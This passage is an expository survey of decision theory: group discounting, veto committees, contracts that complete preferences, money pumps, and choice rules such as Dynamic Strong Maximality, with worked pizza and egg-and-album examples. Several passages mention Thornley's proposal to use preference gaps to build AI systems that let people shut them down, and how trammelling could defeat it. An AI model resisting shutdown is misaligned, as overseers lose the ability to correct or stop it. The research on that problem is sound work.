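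If Ruth and Leo averaged their discount factors and always used 0.6, they would be time consistent but would sometimes choose a stream that both of them like less. Compare 20 units in each of three periods with 23.5, then 8, then 30. Both prefer the second stream, Ruth by 55.0 to 54.2 and Leo by 28.6 to 27.8. With a discount factor of 0.6, the first stream wins by 39.2 to 39.1. Leo likes the larger first amount and Ruth likes the larger last one, but at 0.6 the loss in the middle period outweighs both gains combined. Jackson and Yariv construct a pair of streams like this for any discount factor that lies between the members' own and matches none of them. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem either, because it leads to cycles unless a majority has the same discount factor or the available streams are very limited.

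Jackson and Yariv suggest that the result may explain why a single person seems impatient about today and patient about next year. If a mind adds up many motives whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it weights a benefit t periods away by 1/(1 + t), which is the hyperbolic formula that psychologists have fitted to human and animal choices. But the curve is weak evidence that the motives exist because, as Jackson and Yariv mention, a single agent who is unsure of the risk that a future reward will vanish can discount in the same way.

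They also ran an experiment in which people chose for others. Tokens of three colours stood for payments on three dates, and each recipient's discount factor determined how much cash the later colours were worth to them. Nobody had to wait for anything, so the choosers' own impatience could not affect their decisions. About three-quarters of the choosers still showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent. Just under a third acted as if they only added up the payoffs, and the rest also gave some weight to equality.

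### What a commitment has to hold in place

Ruth and Leo can block the outsider's second trade by irreversibly agreeing in period zero to keep the claim on 15 units. They then receive what they paid the first fee for. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups that give weight to more than one member will either need commitments like this or keep reversing their decisions.

The same result follows if the pair keeps using the weights implicit in its first decision. In period zero, the pair multiplies Ruth's utility in period five by 0.9⁵ and Leo's by 0.3⁵, so hers counts 243 times as much. If it still uses that ratio when period five arrives, it keeps to its plan. The reversal happens because the pair resets the weights to be equal. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) reports that when a group's weights vary over time, they must follow a specific rule for its preferences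 to be time consistent. As in Critch's theorem, a stable plan requires one member's influence to grow, but here the more patient member gains influence, rather than the one who predicts more accurately.

*Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes time consistency, which requires a plan that is best at one date to remain best at every later date, from time invariance, which requires preferences to stay the same when all the dates shift equally. The two are easy to confuse because an individual with a constant discount factor has both. A pair that keeps its original weights is time consistent but not time invariant. If a new pair with the same tastes as Ruth and Leo formed in period five, they would take 10 units at once, while Ruth and Leo would wait for 15. The weights are a hidden state, like the division of wealth in a market, and they explain why the two pairs choose differently despite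 having the same tastes.

Keeping the weights becomes harder on Leo as time passes. After twenty periods, Ruth's utility counts about 3.5 billion times as much as his. He can accept this in period zero because he cares so little about period twenty. When period twenty comes, he will want to renegotiate, and doing so will often increase the equally weighted sum of their utilities.

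## Contracts between members that complete the group's preferences

Ruth and Leo need a commitment to carry out a plan they have already made, while the members of a veto committee may need one to benefit from trade at all. In 2019 Wentworth argued that such a committee need not pursue a dominated strategy, even though no utility function represents its preferences. He and David Lorell withdrew that claim in 2023 in *Why Not Subagents?*. Soares had persuaded Wentworth that a committee with preference gaps passes up gains that all its members want, which gives them a reason to sign a contract that removes the gaps. Wentworth returned to the argument when Thornley proposed using preference gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down, a proposal that works only if the gaps last.

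### What vetoes cost

In his debate with Wentworth about markets, Soares considered two traders, Alice and Bob, who get two offers. The first would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would have gained one pepper.

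Alice and Bob could also gain without the gift. Suppose they can't trade with each other and only one offer will come. Either Alice will gain $1 million and Bob will lose $1, or the reverse, with equal chances. If both keep their vetoes, whoever would lose $1 will block the offer. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain almost $500,000.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two people, David and John, who share a pizza. Both like sausage best (4 points) and plain cheese least (0 points), but they disagree about the pizzas in between.

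| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose these are the only two swaps anyone offers. Each evening the pair starts with a mushroom or an anchovy pizza, with equal probability, and gets one offer to swap that pizza. The table shows each member's expected utility.

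| Who gives up his veto | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1.5 |
| Only John | 3 | 1 |
| Only David | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2 |

The two members do better if both give up their vetoes than if neither does, but each does better by keeping his own, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding contract is one way to resolve it.

They must sign the contract before they know which pizza they will start with. Once they have anchovy, the only possible swap hurts David, so he won't sign. Even with the contract, one of them ends each evening with a pizza he likes less than the one he would have kept without it. So vetoing is a dominated strategy only when judged by what each member expects beforehand. If both offers came on the same evening, in the right order, accepting both would take the pair from mushroom to pepperoni for certain.

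### Balancing the concessions

Giving up both vetoes doesn't always help both members. If the pair starts with anchovy on three evenings out of four, David gets 2.5 and John gets 1.25 with vetoes. Without vetoes, John gets 2.5 but David gets only 2.25, because David gives up anchovy much more often than he gains it.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of one in three. The pair gains an anchovy pizza on a quarter of evenings and loses one on a third of three-quarters, which is also a quarter. It has anchovy as often as before, but has pepperoni on the quarter of evenings when it would have had mushroom. David expects 2.75 and John expects 1.5, each 0.25 more than before.

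Both members gain if David's chance of giving up his veto is anywhere between one in six and two in three. David would prefer a chance near the bottom of this range, and John would prefer one near the top. With one in three, the only change is from mushroom to pepperoni, so both gain as long as both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and they don't need to compare how strongly they feel.

In this example, the contract has the same effect as maximising a weighted sum in which David's utility counts twice as much as John's. Mushroom scores 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, while anchovy and pepperoni both score 7. The pair always gives up mushroom for anchovy, and the random draw settles the tie between anchovy and pepperoni.

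A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that a random contract can still miss sure gains. Suppose the pair starts with mushroom and is offered anchovy and then pepperoni on the same evening. Two times in three, David still has his veto, so they stop at anchovy. John is then worse off than at the start, although both could have gained for certain. Wentworth replied that the argument works as long as some contract improves on vetoes, and that another contract might do better. This is a fair defence of the contract as an example, but it doesn't explain how the members would find a better one.

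### The general claim and its proof

Wentworth and Lorell extend the claim to any system that has finitely many states and accepts a move exactly when it prefers the new state. They claim that one can complete its preferences, perhaps at random, in a way that only shifts probability from less preferred states to more preferred ones.

The size of the shift depends on what they call strong incompleteness. A system's preferences are strongly incomplete if there are three states A, B and C such that it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. No utility function can represent such preferences by treating a missing preference as indifference, because A and B would both need the same number as C.

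The first step of the proof is to find probabilities that leave C exactly as common as it was originally. Add a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q. Raising p makes C more common and raising q makes it less common, both continuously. Set both to 1. If this makes C more common than it was originally, keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0, C would be less common than it was originally, so some value of p in between leaves it exactly as common. If setting both to 1 makes C less common, keep p at 1 and lower q instead. Either way, the net effect is to replace some A with B.

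The second step constructs a utility function for any system whose preferences are not strongly incomplete. It first groups states between which the system has no preference. If the system has no preference between X and Y and none between Y and Z, then it has none between X and Z, since otherwise its preferences over the three would be strongly incomplete. The system therefore has no preference between any two states in the same group.

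Suppose the system prefers a state X to a state T in another group, and let T' be any other state in T's group. The system must have a preference between X and T', or else X, T and T' would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer T' to X, because it would then prefer T' to T, which is in the same group. So it prefers X to every state in T's group, and the same reasoning applies to the other states in X's group. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and each group's rank can serve as the utility of its states.

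For example, suppose David keeps his veto after the random draw. The pair then ranks the options, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, anchovy tied with pepperoni, and sausage, with utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If David has to give up his veto, pepperoni moves above anchovy, which makes five ranks. A utility function fits the pair's preferences in both cases.

The last step is that a system with strongly incomplete preferences can improve on them by contract, so it has a reason to change them. Only preferences that a utility function represents are stable in this sense. Wentworth and Lorell assume that members can write any contract and that the set of possible contracts is compact, which roughly means that a series of better and better contracts has a limit that is also a contract. There is then some contract that can't be improved on for everyone, and only a breakdown in bargaining can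 stop the members from reaching one. Wentworth and Lorell don't work out which completion the members will choose when there are many gaps. In a comment, one of the two accepted this step but wished it were more constructive.

The proof gives only a ranking of states, which is weaker than an expected utility function. A commenter pointed out that the group's preferences over lotteries might still violate independence, and wondered whether contracts that restore completeness might cause this. Wentworth said he hadn't looked into independence much. The pizza contract doesn't cause a violation, because it maximises a weighted sum. But a group that chose each contract by maximising the product of its members' gains could violate independence, as Ann and Bob did over their prize.

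### Gaps that look like indifference

When David keeps his veto, the construction gives anchovy and pepperoni the same utility, but the pair isn't indifferent between them. Adding a coin to the pepperoni won't change David's mind if he cares more about the topping than the coin. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating such a pair as indifferent but requiring a small incentive before it trades. However, a small incentive, like the coin, doesn't settle a preference gap.

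The problem appears once the list of states includes pepperoni with a coin. Both members prefer it to plain pepperoni, but they disagree about how either compares with anchovy. The pair's preferences are therefore strongly incomplete again, which gives the members a reason to write another contract. Whether a gap counts as strong incompleteness depends on which small improvements the list includes. A contract to maximise the weighted sum would avoid this, because the coin would break the tie.

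In a commenter's more serious example, John and David each prefer living to dying, and neither would trade his own life for the other's. If the only two states are one where only John survives and one where only David does, the construction gives both the same utility. This fits their refusal to trade, but it would be strange to say that the pair doesn't mind which of them dies.

### Planning ahead

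David and John judge each swap by the pizza it immediately leaves them with, yet they sign a contract for the sake of later swaps. Wentworth and Lorell call this combination "inconsistently myopic". They say it can make sense, for example when evolution, machine-learning training or a far-sighted designer shapes the preferences of short-sighted traders. Otherwise, members who plan ahead when they sign should also plan ahead when they trade.

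This can reverse the case for a contract. Suppose a vegetarian comes by late every evening and offers a sausage pizza in exchange for a mushroom one, but won't take any other kind. If the pair starts with anchovy three evenings out of four, vetoes now give David 3.25 and John 1.75, because every mushroom pizza becomes sausage. The random contract leaves both worse off, still giving them 2.75 and 1.5, because they have already traded away their mushroom pizzas by the time the vegetarian arrives.

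Wentworth and Lorell fix this by ranking pizzas by what each member expects to end up with if they hold that pizza now. Since the members will later trade a mushroom pizza for sausage, it is worth 4 to both of them, and neither would swap it for pepperoni or anchovy. We can then repeat the argument for a contract using these values.

But the values can change during the evening. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the vegetarian will come, mushroom is worth 2.8 to David and 3.2 to John, so both prefer it to pepperoni. If the chance falls to 20 per cent, mushroom is worth 1.6 to David and 2.4 to John, and both prefer pepperoni. A contract that fixed one ranking for the whole evening would be wrong for part of it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that members may need to commit to a policy specifying what to accept at each time and after each piece of news. They leave the details of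 that version to others.

### Different forecasts

The contract also assumes that David and John agree about which offers will come. Suppose David thinks they will start with mushroom on one evening in four, while John thinks it will be three in five. If John gives up his veto for certain, he expects to gain only if David gives up his with a probability above three in four, but David expects to gain only if that probability is below two in three. Lowering both members' probabilities by the same factor doesn't help, because only the ratio between them matters, so no contract of this kind appeals to both. Wentworth and Lorell note that members with different beliefs can also bet with each other or buy insurance, and that this might rescue the argument.

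If David and John can pay each other, they don't need to agree on a forecast. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each. When they hold mushroom, David gains 2 from switching to anchovy and John loses 1, so David can pay John $1.50 not to veto the swap. When they hold anchovy, John can pay David $1.50 to accept pepperoni. Either way, each gains 0.5 that evening, twice the 0.25 each gained from the random contract, and neither has to sign anything before they know the evening's pizza. The pepper that Alice gave Bob worked the same way.

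### Private information

Payments have their own difficulty, because David and John must agree on a price. If David doesn't know how much John dislikes anchovy, John has a reason to exaggerate. David also has a reason to pretend he barely likes it.

John's veto is like an object that he owns and David might want to buy. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied such sales. They assumed that the buyer's and seller's values for the object are independent, that each value can lie anywhere within some range, and that the two ranges overlap. Each side knows only its own value and takes part only if it expects not to lose. They proved that, without a subsidy from outside, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that a sale happens exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

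The reason is easiest to see when each value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. If every worthwhile sale happens, a buyer who values the object at v gets it with probability v. The buyer could pretend to value it slightly less to pay less. To make honesty worthwhile, the buyer's gain must increase with v at a rate equal to the chance of getting the object, so it is at least v²/2, which averages one-sixth of a dollar. By the same reasoning, the seller must also gain an average of one-sixth. But the sales create only one-sixth in total, so someone else has to supply the missing sixth.

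Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example is for the buyer and seller each to name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, to trade at the average. In equilibrium, they trade only if the buyer's value is at least 25 cents higher than the seller's. For example, a seller who values the object at 40 cents asks for about 52 cents, and a buyer who values it at 60 cents offers about 48, so there is no sale. The procedure loses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the smallest gains, so it still achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

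The result bears on Wentworth and Lorell's challenge to economists who deny that markets act like a single agent. If a group could gain by completing its preferences, an outsider could arrange the contract and keep a share of the gains, so Wentworth and Lorell ask why these economists aren't rich yet. One commenter imagined an entrepreneur offering such a deal to residents who keep vetoing each other's projects. But in the example above, an outsider who wanted every worthwhile sale to happen would have to pay a subsidy as large as the total gains, so an outsider can make money only by letting some of those sales fail.

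There are several ways around the theorem. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work found efficient procedures that need no subsidy if people can't withdraw after learning their own values. Members who sign a contract before they know their own tastes could use one of these. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) drops the assumption that the value of money is separate from the value of the object. It finds that efficient trade is possible if people want the object more as they get richer and their private information doesn't affect their utility too much.

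Members who deal with each other many times can also do better. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) considers many independent copies of the same decision and limits how often each person can report each value. If a seller's value is equally likely to be any of five amounts, they must report each amount in a fifth of the cases. Exaggerating in one case then uses up a high report that the seller may need more in another. As the number of cases grows, people report almost honestly and the share of wrong decisions shrinks towards zero. This requires everyone to know how often each value occurs, but a pair who share a pizza every evening could learn that.

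Private information about how strongly members feel is less of a problem for the random contract, because its balanced version depends only on their rankings and the expected offers. David and John can therefore improve on vetoes without revealing how much they like anchovy. They may still fail to sign if each holds out for better odds.

### When members keep their vetoes

Drawing up and enforcing a contract can cost members more than they gain from it. In the example, David and John each gain 0.25 from the random contract, so they won't sign if it costs each of them more than that. Another commenter pointed out that members may also care about how they reach a deal. If they dislike negotiating, for instance, or object to letting a random draw settle the matter, they may prefer to leave the group's preferences incomplete.

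Sometimes a contract offers no gain. If nobody ever offers anchovy for mushroom, John's veto never comes into play and he has nothing to give David in return. Irreversible losses can also rule out a gain. A commenter added imprisonment to the example about life and death. If David is dead, both prefer that John be free rather than in prison, but they disagree about how either outcome compares with one in which David is alive and John is dead. These preferences are strongly incomplete. To gain as in the pizza example, the pair would have to go from John in prison and David dead, to David alive and John dead, to John free and David dead, which would require bringing first David and then John back to life.

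Wentworth replied that one can still fill such a gap, because adding a preference about a trade that never happens makes no difference to the pair. He is right, but the pair then has no reason to fill the gap, which weakens the conclusion. Someone else suggested making a contract today about who will die tomorrow. The first commenter doubted that this would work for two people on a desert island waiting for a boat with room for one, because neither would agree to give up the place and they seemed more likely to fight over it.

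Soares limited his claim to agents capable of making such agreements. In his account of the debate, Wentworth said that no argument would persuade a pancreas and a thalamus to start making side trades. Soares accepted that many existing systems avoid money pumps but still miss certain gains. For more capable agents, Thornley disputes the argument's starting assumption, because an agent with preference gaps can use choice rules other than vetoing each offer in isolation.

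## Choice rules that keep preference gaps without loss

Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that their committee loses because it judges each offer by itself, not because it has preference gaps. An agent with the same gaps could look ahead to later offers and remember earlier ones. The simplest money pump against preference gaps shows how this would help.

### A pump that forces nothing

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this pump in 1997, and Gustafsson works through it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose Clara has a Fabergé egg and a dollar. She has a preference gap between these and her lost wedding album, and another between the album and the egg alone, but she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg without it. A dealer tells her that he will make two offers:

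1. She can swap the egg and the dollar for the album.
2. If she accepts, she can then swap the album for the egg alone.

Clara prefers neither option at the second offer, so she may take either. Looking ahead doesn't tell her what to do at the first offer, because she can't predict which option she would pick later, and she doesn't rank the album below what she has. So nothing seems to stop her from accepting both offers, which would leave her with the egg but without the dollar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls this a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems fine but the choices together serve the person badly.

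The pump is non-forcing, because Clara could refuse either offer without acting against any preference. If she stops after the first, the dealer has given up an album for an egg and a dollar, a trade he may not have wanted. Gustafsson agrees that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit anyone. But he thinks that accepting both offers would be irrational, and that a theory of rationality should identify which acceptance was the mistake.

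### Never going below what one turned down

Thornley proposes that an agent who has turned down an option should never choose anything they rank below it. If Clara gives up the egg and the dollar, under this rule she must refuse the egg alone and keep the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she has none between the album and the egg.

He also proves that the rule never conflicts with a strict preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance what it will be offered, and can predict its later choices and reason backwards from them.

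Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because the agent prefers A to B, but it prefers B to C. By transitivity, it also prefers A to C, so both remaining options are worse than A. An agent that foresaw this would have taken A, so the conflict never arises. Thornley notes that the proof extends easily to longer series of choices.

The proof fails without transitivity. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C but has a preference gap between A and C. It might turn down A, expecting to end up with C. It would then have to choose between B and C, but the rule forbids B, and the agent can't choose C because it prefers B.

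It also matters whether the agent knows in advance what it will be offered. Suppose Clara swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, the album burns, and the dealer offers her the egg alone. She ranks both the egg alone and nothing below what she gave up, so the rule forbids her both to accept and to refuse. Thornley says that when an agent doesn't know what is coming, one can blame a loss on its ignorance instead of its preferences. That is a fair defence of incomplete preferences, but most real agents choose without knowing what they will be offered next, and they need a rule for those choices too.

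### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen proposed such a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, written in 2023. *Theory and Decision* has since accepted a paper by Petersen on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*. DSM compares whole plans, which specify what to do at every choice the agent might reach, including after each possible result of chance.

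The rule builds on strong maximality, a test for single choices from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The usual test accepts an option if the agent prefers no other available option to it. Strong maximality also rejects an option if the agent is indifferent between it and one already rejected. Suppose someone prefers a blue car to a red one, is indifferent between red and green, and has a preference gap between green and blue. The usual test accepts the green car, but strong maximality rejects it because the person is indifferent between it and the red car, which is rejected because they prefer the blue one.

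Bradley shows that his test always leaves at least one option to choose if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. Suzumura consistency means that if the agent ranks each option in a cycle at least as high as the next, none of those rankings is a strict preference. The car buyer's preferences meet this condition even though they are not transitive.

A DSM agent may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

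1. It passes Bradley's test among the plans that are still open.
2. No plan that was open at an earlier choice has already ruled it out.

If preferences are transitive, one plan rules out another only if the agent prefers it.

At the start, Clara has three plans, which end with the egg and the dollar, the album, or the egg alone. She prefers the egg and the dollar to the egg alone, so the third plan is ruled out. Once she has the album, both remaining plans pass Bradley's test, but ending with the egg alone was already ruled out, so she keeps the album. The second condition, which excludes plans ruled out earlier, only decides between plans that pass Bradley's test, so it never makes her act against a preference.

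DSM also works in the fire case. Suppose Clara knew from the start that the album had a small chance of burning, and that the dealer would then offer her the egg. Her plan to swap for the album, and to take the egg if the album burned, was acceptable because it would probably end with the album. She can therefore take the egg after a fire, even though it is worse than what she gave up.

### What Petersen proves

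Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if neither forcing nor non-forcing money pumps work on it. Suzumura consistency is enough to prevent forcing pumps when nothing is uncertain, even if the agent judges each offer by itself. To prevent non-forcing pumps as well, the agent has to look ahead. Decision theorists disagree about how it should do so, and Petersen considers three kinds of agent:

- A naive agent chooses a plan that looks acceptable now, without asking whether it will stick to it, and does the same again at the next choice.
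- A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them.
- A resolute agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it later prefers to do something else.

The table shows when agents of each kind are invulnerable if their preferences are Suzumura consistent and don't change. The first two follow DSM.

| Agent | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
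| Naive | Always | If no event's probability depends on what the agent plans to do after it |
| Sophisticated | Always | Always |
| Resolute | Always | Always |

The condition for naive agents excludes some unusual cases. Suppose a driver can read people's intentions and gives a stranded traveller a lift only if he plans to pay her on arrival. A naive traveller plans to pay, gets the lift, and then prefers to keep his money. A sophisticated traveller never makes a plan he would abandon, so he doesn't get the lift. Petersen notes that agents with complete preferences face the same restriction, so it isn't caused by preference gaps.

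Sophisticated agents have a different difficulty. When an agent has no preference at a later choice, it can't predict what it will do, so it can't reason backwards from that choice. Petersen uses a method from Wlodek Rabinowicz, which is to solve the whole problem once for each option the agent might choose at that point and then compare the solutions.

Bradley's test alone isn't enough, because an option can pass a series of small comparisons but fail when all the options are compared together. Suppose the car buyer can take the blue car now or choose between red and green later. They are indifferent between red and green, so they might pick green. They have no preference between green and blue, so they might pass up the blue car and end up with the green one, which Bradley's test would have rejected if all three had been available at once. Petersen proves that DSM prevents this.

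Petersen gives no formal proof for resolute agents, because by definition they never switch to a plan that looked worse at the start. The other proofs assume that the agent has exact probabilities. Petersen argues that some of a DSM agent's gaps will remain however many choices it faces, though one commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suspected that the agent gives them up at the first step.

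### DSM and the pizza offers

In *Why Not Subagents?*, David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom but disagree about how either compares with anchovy. Suppose they have a mushroom pizza and know that someone will offer them anchovy for it, and then pepperoni for the anchovy. Under the veto rule, John blocks the first swap and they keep the mushroom pizza. DSM rules out the plan that ends with mushroom because both prefer the one that ends with pepperoni. They must therefore accept the first swap, and may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. So Thornley is right that the loss comes from the veto rule, since under DSM the pair keeps its preference gaps without missing a gain that both members want.

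DSM may leave John worse off, though. He likes anchovy less than mushroom, so he loses out if the pair stops at anchovy when his veto would have kept them at mushroom. The pair still hasn't followed a dominated plan, because David likes anchovy best of the three. DSM guarantees only that no other plan would have been better for both of them. That may be enough for a single agent whose gaps don't come from members with their own interests. A group of real subagents would still need to give John a reason to accept DSM in place of his veto.

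The version with only one offer per evening raises another problem. Before learning which pizza they will start with, both members expect more from accepting both possible swaps than from refusing both, so DSM rules out a plan to refuse both. But once the pizza arrives, keeping it looks acceptable, whichever it is. To avoid the loss, the pair must choose a plan for both pizzas in advance and stick to it. Its choice with a mushroom pizza then depends on what it would have done with an anchovy one.

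### What the agent has to remember

Both rules make choices depend on the past. Clara may swap the album for the egg alone if she inherited the album, but not if she traded the egg and a dollar for it. Past offers are therefore a hidden state, like the division of wealth in a market. An agent that forgot them could go through the pump repeatedly, losing a dollar each time.

If preferences are transitive, Thornley's rule doesn't require the agent to remember every offer. Suppose the agent has turned down two options and prefers one to the other. Anything it ranks below the worse one it also ranks below the better one, so it can forget the worse one.

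### Gustafsson's case against looking back

Gustafsson thinks the past shouldn't matter in this way. Under his principle of decision-tree separability, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once Clara has the album, she can no longer get the egg and the dollar, so he thinks it's irrelevant that she gave them up, and it would not be irrational for her to swap the album for the egg alone.

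Since accepting both offers is irrational, he concludes that the mistake must be accepting the first. Clara would also regret that choice, because in accepting the second offer she only gave up an album she doesn't prefer to the egg. He adds that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the agent will do later, so accepting the first offer is irrational even if Clara goes on to keep the album. More generally, he thinks an agent should not give up an option for a later choice between a worse version of that option and something the agent doesn't prefer to the original.

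This caution protects Clara from the first pump, but Gustafsson constructs another that exploits it. This time she starts with the egg and two dollars, and she has a preference gap between anything that includes the egg and anything that includes the album. The dealer tells her that he will offer her the following in exchange for what she has, one at a time, and will stop as soon as she accepts:

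1. The egg and one dollar
2. The egg alone
3. The album and one dollar
4. The album alone

Clara reasons backwards. At the fourth offer she has no preference, so she might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing could leave her with the album alone, which is worse than the album and a dollar, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to them, so being cautious, she would accept. At the second, she is in effect choosing between the egg alone and the album with a dollar, so she might accept or refuse. At the first, refusing could leave her with the egg alone, which is worse than the egg and a dollar, and couldn't leave her with anything better. So she accepts and loses a dollar, although she could have kept everything by refusing all four offers. This pump is forcing, because a cautious agent in her position has to pay.

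DSM blocks it. The plan of refusing every offer rules out the first two, and the third offer rules out the fourth. Clara therefore ends up with either the egg and two dollars or the album and one dollar.

Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He grants that his argument would fail if rationality required this, but he doesn't think it does. Clara's only reason for not planning to take the album alone was that she could have had the album and a dollar. That option is gone by the fourth offer, so he sees nothing irrational about taking the album alone.

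Gustafsson may be right about this, but it doesn't follow that an agent with preference gaps will lose anything. Separability permits Clara to take the album alone, but she can always refuse it. Gustafsson himself says that sticking to a plan in this way conflicts with separability only if rationality requires it. He also has to claim that Clara would be irrational to accept the first offer in the simple pump even if she is certain she would keep the album. He admits this may seem puzzling, and it is hard to see what she would be doing wrong, since she gives up nothing she cares about more than the album.

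To predict what a machine will do, we only need to know whether it follows the rule. If it reliably does, and Thornley's three assumptions hold, a dealer can't pump it, even if breaking the rule would have been rational. But Gustafsson's argument counts against assuming that capable agents will follow the rule just because they have preferences. When Clara's only options are the album and the egg, her preferences between them give her no reason to refuse the egg. Something else, such as habit or its design, has to make an agent take its earlier choices into account.

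### Gambles on things one can't compare

Preference gaps also cause trouble when a single choice involves chance. The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed the problem in 2010, using cases known as opaque sweetening. Suppose a fair coin decides what Clara gets from each of two gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Egg | Album |
| Sweetened | Album and $1 | Egg and $1 |

Both gambles give her an equal chance of the egg or the album, and the sweetened one always adds a dollar. But however the coin lands, she won't prefer what she gets from the sweetened gamble to what the plain one would have given her.

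Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that Clara should prefer the sweetened gamble. They rely on stochastic dominance, which here requires her to prefer a gamble that gives her the same chances of better outcomes. Under the opposing principle, statewise maximality, she need not prefer the sweetened gamble, because it can't give her an outcome she prefers to the one she would otherwise have had.

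One argument for statewise maximality is that Clara may defer to her better-informed self, who will know how the coin landed and won't prefer the sweetened gamble. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference doesn't always make sense. Suppose one gamble adds a dollar to the egg on heads and another adds it on tails. Clara knows she won't be indifferent between their outcomes after the toss, but she should still be indifferent between the gambles now.

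Another argument is that what matters is getting outcomes one prefers, so a state in which Clara has no preference should count as neutral. But this can produce a cycle. Suppose three states are equally likely:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Egg and $1 | Album | Egg |
| Second | Egg | Egg and $1 | Album |
| Third | Album | Egg | Egg and $1 |

The first gamble is better than the second in state 1, the second is better than the third in state 2, and the third is better than the first in state 3. Every other comparison is neutral. If neutral states don't count, Clara prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The philosopher Ryan Doody says she may choose the first over the second, but denies that she must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson reply that his reasons for permitting the choice are also reasons to prefer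 the first gamble.

They think one should look instead at what makes each outcome attractive. Someone who can't decide whether to be a lawyer or a poet might care about both pay and fulfilment. If a coin decides the career, a sweetened gamble offers an extra dollar of pay and the same chance of fulfilling work. Francis and Gustafsson also derive their conclusion from transitivity, the sure-thing principle, and the claim that one may judge gambles by their probabilities at least when no gaps are involved. (The sure-thing principle says, roughly, that if you would prefer a gamble whether or not some event happens, you should prefer it before you know.)

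If they are right, gaps cause a problem only for agents that compare gambles one state at a time. A veto committee doesn't have to do this if its members maximise expected utility. Every member who likes money gives the sweetened gamble a higher expected utility, so the committee prefers it. Petersen also represents an agent's preferences with a set of utility functions, so a DSM agent can satisfy stochastic dominance here too.

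Such an agent may still have a preference that looks odd. In another of Francis and Gustafsson's examples, someone can either take a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday or toss a coin between one that pays $100,000 with 55 days and one that pays $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so they might prefer the first job to the coin toss even if they don't prefer it to either of the other jobs. A veto committee could easily have this preference. If one member cares only about pay and the other only about holidays, they disagree about how the first job compares with each of the other two, but both prefer it to the coin toss.

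Thornley's rule also has a weakness with gambles if an agent applies it only to final outcomes. Suppose Clara takes the sweetened gamble. If she gets the album and a dollar, a dealer will offer to swap them for the egg alone, and if she gets the egg and a dollar, he will offer to swap them for the album alone. She has no preference in either case, and neither swap leaves her with something worse than an outcome she turned down. But if she would accept whichever swap she is offered, she has in effect gone back to the plain gamble.

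DSM rules out this plan before the toss. It allows Clara to accept the swap after heads only if she would have refused the one after tails. This conflicts with separability even more sharply than refusing to trade the album for the egg did, because her choice now depends on what she would have done if the coin had landed differently.

### Pumps that don't need completeness

Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, but his arguments against cycles of strict preference and for a weaker form of independence don't. Under this weaker form, an agent that prefers X to Y must not prefer a gamble with some chance of Y to an otherwise identical gamble with the same chance of X.

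Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, but prefers a coin toss between coffee and water to one between tea and water. They already have the toss between coffee and water. A dealer will offer to swap the coffee for tea if the coin gives them coffee, unless they pay him a penny before the toss not to. They know they would accept the swap, so refusing to pay would in effect give them the toss between tea and water. They like that toss less, so they pay the penny, although they could have kept the original toss for free by refusing to pay and then refusing the swap.

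Neither Thornley's rule nor DSM can prevent this loss, because neither overrides strict preferences, and the person strictly prefers tea once the coin has landed on coffee. A resolute agent could refuse the tea, but only by acting against that preference.

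## Whether these rules amount to complete preferences

An agent that follows DSM avoids losses by refusing some options that its preferences alone would allow. Clara, who gave up the egg and a dollar for the album, won't then swap the album for the egg alone. Someone who saw only this refusal might think she prefers the album. After many such refusals, the agent may end up acting as if it had a complete ranking. This effect, called trammelling, could defeat Thornley's plan to use preference gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down.

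### What an agent may choose and what it does choose

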